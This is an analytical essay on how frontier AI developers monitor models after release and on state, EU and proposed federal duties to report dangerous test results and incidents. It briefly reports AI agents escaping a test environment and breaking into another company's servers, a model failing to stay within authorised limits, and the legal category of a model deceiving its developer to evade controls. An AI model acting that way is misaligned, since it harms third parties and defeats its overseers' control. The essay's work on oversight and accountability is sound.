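Few companies seem well prepared to monitor their AI products after release. Williams and Scurrell cite research that found plans for this in only 9% of the AI-based health tools registered with the FDA. Frontier developers can do better because they usually run their models on their own servers, although reading people's conversations raises privacy problems. Once they publish a model's weights, they can no longer see most of its use.

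Monitoring can also cover models that a company uses only internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls regular assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. An evaluator who returns every few months can check whether earlier conclusions still hold and study incidents that happened between visits.

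Monitoring after release detects failures only once they have happened. That is acceptable for a misdirected email, which the developer can learn from and perhaps compensate for, but not for a model that helps someone start an epidemic. Testers with only a week or two before release should therefore spend most of that time on harms that nobody could reverse, and leave more of the common, repairable failures to monitoring.

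## Legal duties and incentives to report adverse findings about AI models

When a test or monitoring system shows that a model is dangerous, the developer is usually the first to know. It may also lose a lot of money by acting on the result or disclosing it.

### What a bad result costs

Suppose the developer that promised extra safeguards for any model able to solve 40 of 100 hacking puzzles has a new model that would earn $5 million a day. If the model solves 39 puzzles, the company can release it tomorrow. If it solves 41, the company must first spend 60 days and $40 million on safeguards, losing $300 million in sales during the delay. It must also withhold the hacking features from most customers, which costs another $100 million in sales. Solving two more puzzles therefore costs the company $440 million, although the model is hardly more dangerous.

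The company can avoid this cost without falsifying anything. It can stop improving the test instructions when the score reaches 39, or decide that two of the 41 solutions were lucky guesses. An engineer might do either for good reasons, so the bias is hard to prove.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A Critical finding can therefore delay research as well as sales.

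A written finding also creates legal exposure. If criminals later use the model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers can cite the test report to show that the company knew of the danger. Reporting a finding to the government also carries risks. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its best models.

However, a developer that misses a danger may lose customers and face lawsuits, and it can fix most problems more cheaply before release than afterwards. But these costs are uncertain and come later, while the 60-day delay starts at once.

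A company can reduce the temptation to stop tests early by requiring safeguards unless tests show that a model doesn't need them. Several developers did this in 2025, when they added safeguards after inconclusive tests of their models' biological weapons risk. Under such a rule, the company gains nothing by stopping a test early, because the safeguards still apply if the test is too weak to show that they are unnecessary.

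### What the states and the European Union require

California was the first American state to write these company promises into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the text in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

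New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adopted the same thresholds. The European Union regulates the most capable models through its AI Act, with details in a voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
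| What a large developer must test | Catastrophic risks, by its own published method | The same | The same, with a yearly outside audit | Large-scale ("systemic") risks, including by trying to make the model misbehave |
| Test results it must report | Public summaries, by release | Public summaries, by release | Public summaries, by release | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office, normally by release |
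| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the Code sets at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

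In all three states, developers must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

None of the three states tells developers which tests to run or what score is too dangerous. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law now requires it to keep these promises, which used to be voluntary. This also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to break than a promise of safeguards at 40 puzzles.

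A company may also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The text seems to allow the developer in the example to raise its threshold from 40 to 45 on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and justify the change at the end of the month. The developer would still have to summarise its test results on the day of release, so an attentive reader might notice the change. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would limit this freedom by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for every framework.

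The state penalties are much smaller than the cost of a bad result. A $1 million fine is about five hours' profit for the developer in the example. If the developer misstated the result to save $440 million and the state proved ten violations, the fines would total at most $10 million in California and $28 million in New York or Illinois. In Europe, a company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined $600 million, which would deter it from misstating the result if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was above about 73%. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty for a single violation is up to $1 million a day, so it would take more than a year to reach $440 million.

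Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face even less risk of punishment by the states because the clauses that set these penalties apply only to large developers.

### Incidents in which nobody is hurt

Under the three state laws, a "critical safety incident" occurs when (1) someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, leading to death or injury; (2) the developer loses control of a model, leading to death or injury; (3) a catastrophic risk materializes, killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage; or (4) a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

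The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, but it excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion is sensible, since a tester who deliberately tries to make a model deceive should not have to file an emergency report each time it does. But it means that even an alarming test result usually does not count as an incident.

The three state laws probably do not require a report when an AI agent escapes from its test environment, breaks into another company's servers and causes $2 million of damage, if nobody is hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. OpenAI's agents did something like this to Hugging Face in July. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that none of the incidents leading AI companies have disclosed so far involved widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion.

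The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control or theft of weights within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was injured. The European Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. These definitions are better for learning from near misses, which is how aviation investigators find many faults before they kill anyone. They would also produce more reports for staff to read. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025) warned that governments would find it hard to define an "adverse event" clearly and to pay for enough staff to monitor the reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

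The due date also depends on when the reporting period starts. In California the developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident. If engineers see suspicious logs on 1 March and finish their investigation on 22 March, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 22 March and has until 6 April to report it. In Illinois the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so if the logs alone support that belief, the report is due on 4 March. New York's rule is similar. The starting point matters more than the difference between 72 hours and 15 days, because an investigation can last for months.

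California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from public-records requests. This gives companies less reason to hide failures, since they can tell the state about one without telling their customers and rivals. The public gets only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If California's first total is zero, the state's narrow definition of an incident may be the reason.

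### Test results that nobody has to publish

The duty to report test results has different gaps. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt even if they are wrong.

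A developer that finds a danger and never releases the model does not have to publish the finding. The state may learn of the danger from the confidential summaries on internal use, if the developer uses the model internally and has assessed that risk.

A larger gap opens after release. Suppose the developer reports a score of 35 on the hacking puzzles, releases the model, and a month later finds a method that raises the score to 55. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no incident, and the company hasn't modified the model, so it owes no new public report. Section 8(e) would oblige a chemical company to tell EPA within 30 days if it learned of a substantial risk from a product already on sale, but the state AI laws have no equivalent. The European Code comes closer, because signatories must update their reports when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

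The states could fill this gap with a short rule, perhaps borrowed from pesticide law. A developer would have to report any later result that was materially worse than the one it published, whether or not its staff thought the difference mattered.

### Three disclosures by OpenAI

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 provides some evidence of how a developer responds to these incentives.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Companies will therefore sometimes announce a finding that restricts what they can sell, and self-imposed thresholds can have some effect. But a high score for hacking is also evidence to customers that a model is powerful, so the announcement may have been partly good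 publicity. California law also already required OpenAI to follow its own framework, so it is unclear from this case what the company would have done without a legal duty.

Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a launch without a regulator ordering it to. However, it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it made the decision about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when another failure would have been unusually damaging. It might choose differently in a quieter year or with a rival about to overtake it. The public learned of the decision from the press, which also shows how little the reporting laws reveal about unreleased models.

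The third disclosure was slower. OpenAI learned in August of a June intrusion into an Australian government portal. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after finding out and 72 to 101 days after the intrusion.

A 72-hour deadline running from the day OpenAI learned of the intrusion would have expired well before then, and a 15-day deadline might have. But we can't tell from the dates alone whether OpenAI was hiding the intrusion, checking that it was real or working out whom to tell, or whether it broke a reporting law. The state laws would probably not have covered the intrusion if nobody was hurt. They also require reports only to American state offices, not to the victim. That is a serious omission, because the victim can change its passwords and look for stolen data, and a state office can't do those things for it.

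All three cases involve findings that eventually became public, so they can't show how often developers withhold bad results. For chemicals, EPA got some idea of how often this happened only by offering reduced penalties in 1991 to companies that turned over results they had failed to report. Nobody has yet made AI developers a similar offer.

### Employees who know about a finding

Until someone searches a developer's files, outsiders depend heavily on employees to report adverse findings. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a serious danger or a violation of the law. This protection does not cover reports to journalists. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and arise from a catastrophic risk, and the employee must have reasonable cause to believe it exists.

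The protection is fairly strong for covered employees. An employee who sues must show that reporting contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can award legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give employees who use it monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. By comparison, someone who reports a chemical risk to EPA has only 30 days to complain of retaliation.

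The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If an engineer in the sales division finds a hidden test result, the state's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a violation, but SB 53 doesn't protect her if she reports a danger that breaks no law. This distinction could matter a lot, since developers can lawfully keep many bad results private. The SB 53 rules also don't cover outside testers or offer a financial reward.

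Illinois gives a similar group of employees much the same rights, although its Act does not itself include California's rule on the burden of proof. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

### Auditors and independent verification organisations

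Independent auditors could find problems that employees are afraid to report. Illinois is the first state to require them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. The company may require the auditor to read the documents on company premises and may forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted version, so officials might not see the passages that the company considers most sensitive.

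The audit covers whether the company complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including whether it followed its own framework, but not whether that framework is any good. A developer that sets its threshold far too high and then follows it would pass, just as a laboratory can follow every rule of good practice while running the wrong study.

The FRONTIER Act would require a similar audit of large developers and a more demanding check of the very largest, defined as companies with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each of these companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its framework, management and safeguards are adequate.

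An IVO would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would have to disclose any material limits on that access in its report. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. This would be a considerable improvement on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, whose text OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve. If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order.

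The standard that the IVO would apply is less convincing. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has an expected loss of $1 billion, so it would pass if it brought $20 billion of benefits. This is a defensible way to make policy, but nobody can yet measure a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If the true chance is one in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and the same model should fail. An IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, and it would probably rely on the developer for that.

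The six-month schedule is also not tied to releases, so a model released in the second month may not appear in a report until the sixth. Regular reviews are better suited to finding out how a company handles bad results in general, including those about models it uses only internally.

### Who should choose and pay the assessor

Anthropic has proposed a different version. In October, Politico reported that the company had privately given members of Congress a draft bill under which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review developers periodically. Under the main terms CNA relays, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the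 model, but no other agency could suspend it.

If the final text matches that account, the 72 hours would start too late. An evaluator who found the danger in the second week of an eight-week assessment might have no duty to report it for another six weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period would start when the IVO reached its conclusion.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in mild terms because it would be subject to the bill, though the duties Baker Botts describes would still burden it. They include mandatory testing, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

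Illinois has the same rule on payment as Anthropic's draft, and so does the FRONTIER Act for its compliance audits. The rule prevents the crudest abuse, a bonus for a clean report. But an assessor also wants the developer to hire it again next year, and the rule doesn't remove that incentive.

Suppose an assessor earns $30 million a year, $10 million of it from one developer. It finds a serious problem with that developer's model and thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer would replace it after a harsh report, an expected loss of $5 million a year. If it stays silent and the problem later comes to light, it loses its licence and all $30 million. Reporting the problem pays better only if the chance of being caught is above one in six. If the developer were its only client, at the same $10 million a year, that chance would have to be above one in two.

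The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the government to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is a well-designed incentive to find and report problems, but it works slowly because inadequate safeguards may not come to light for years.

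Letting someone other than the developer choose the assessor would help more. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It is also far easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than to recheck a judgment about catastrophic risk.

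Government testers would have no clients to please, and they can use classified information. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is small and has become less open, and its staff report to politicians who may want a particular answer. Officials may also want to buy the models they are testing. In aviation, the FAA delegated checks to Boeing's employees partly because it could not hire enough engineers, and an AI agency would face the same shortage.

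A sensible compromise would be for the government to license private assessors, assign them to developers and pay them from an industry levy, while its own testers repeat a few of the most important assessments. The levy would have precedent, since New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws once these take effect in January 2027. Finding enough assessors with no ties to the developers would be harder.

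The field is small, as the contributors to a recent report show. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, advises California on how to carry out SB 53. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. A member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before moving, and nothing suggests that it is biased. But a rule barring assessors from any recent connection with a developer would exclude many of the people who know most about the subject.

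Singer and colleagues argue that California should trust companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check what the companies claim. They want the state to increase its supply of evaluators and assessors, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They also treat some apparently minor choices as important, such as how much detail a framework must contain and how officials sort incident reports. That emphasis seems right, since the precision of a law doesn't determine how well officials enforce it.

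### Which duties will last

In early December 2026, only the Californian and European duties were in force. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

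Congress could replace that standard. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. In exchange, it would define incidents more broadly and set larger fines nationwide. Anthropic's draft bill would override some of the same state laws. Neither proposal had become law, and Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act, including the part on state laws. In November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft.

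Illinois has tried to protect its audit requirement in case Congress passes a weaker one. All three states can let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of their own, but Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois law. That condition would have no effect if a federal law overrode the Illinois Act altogether.
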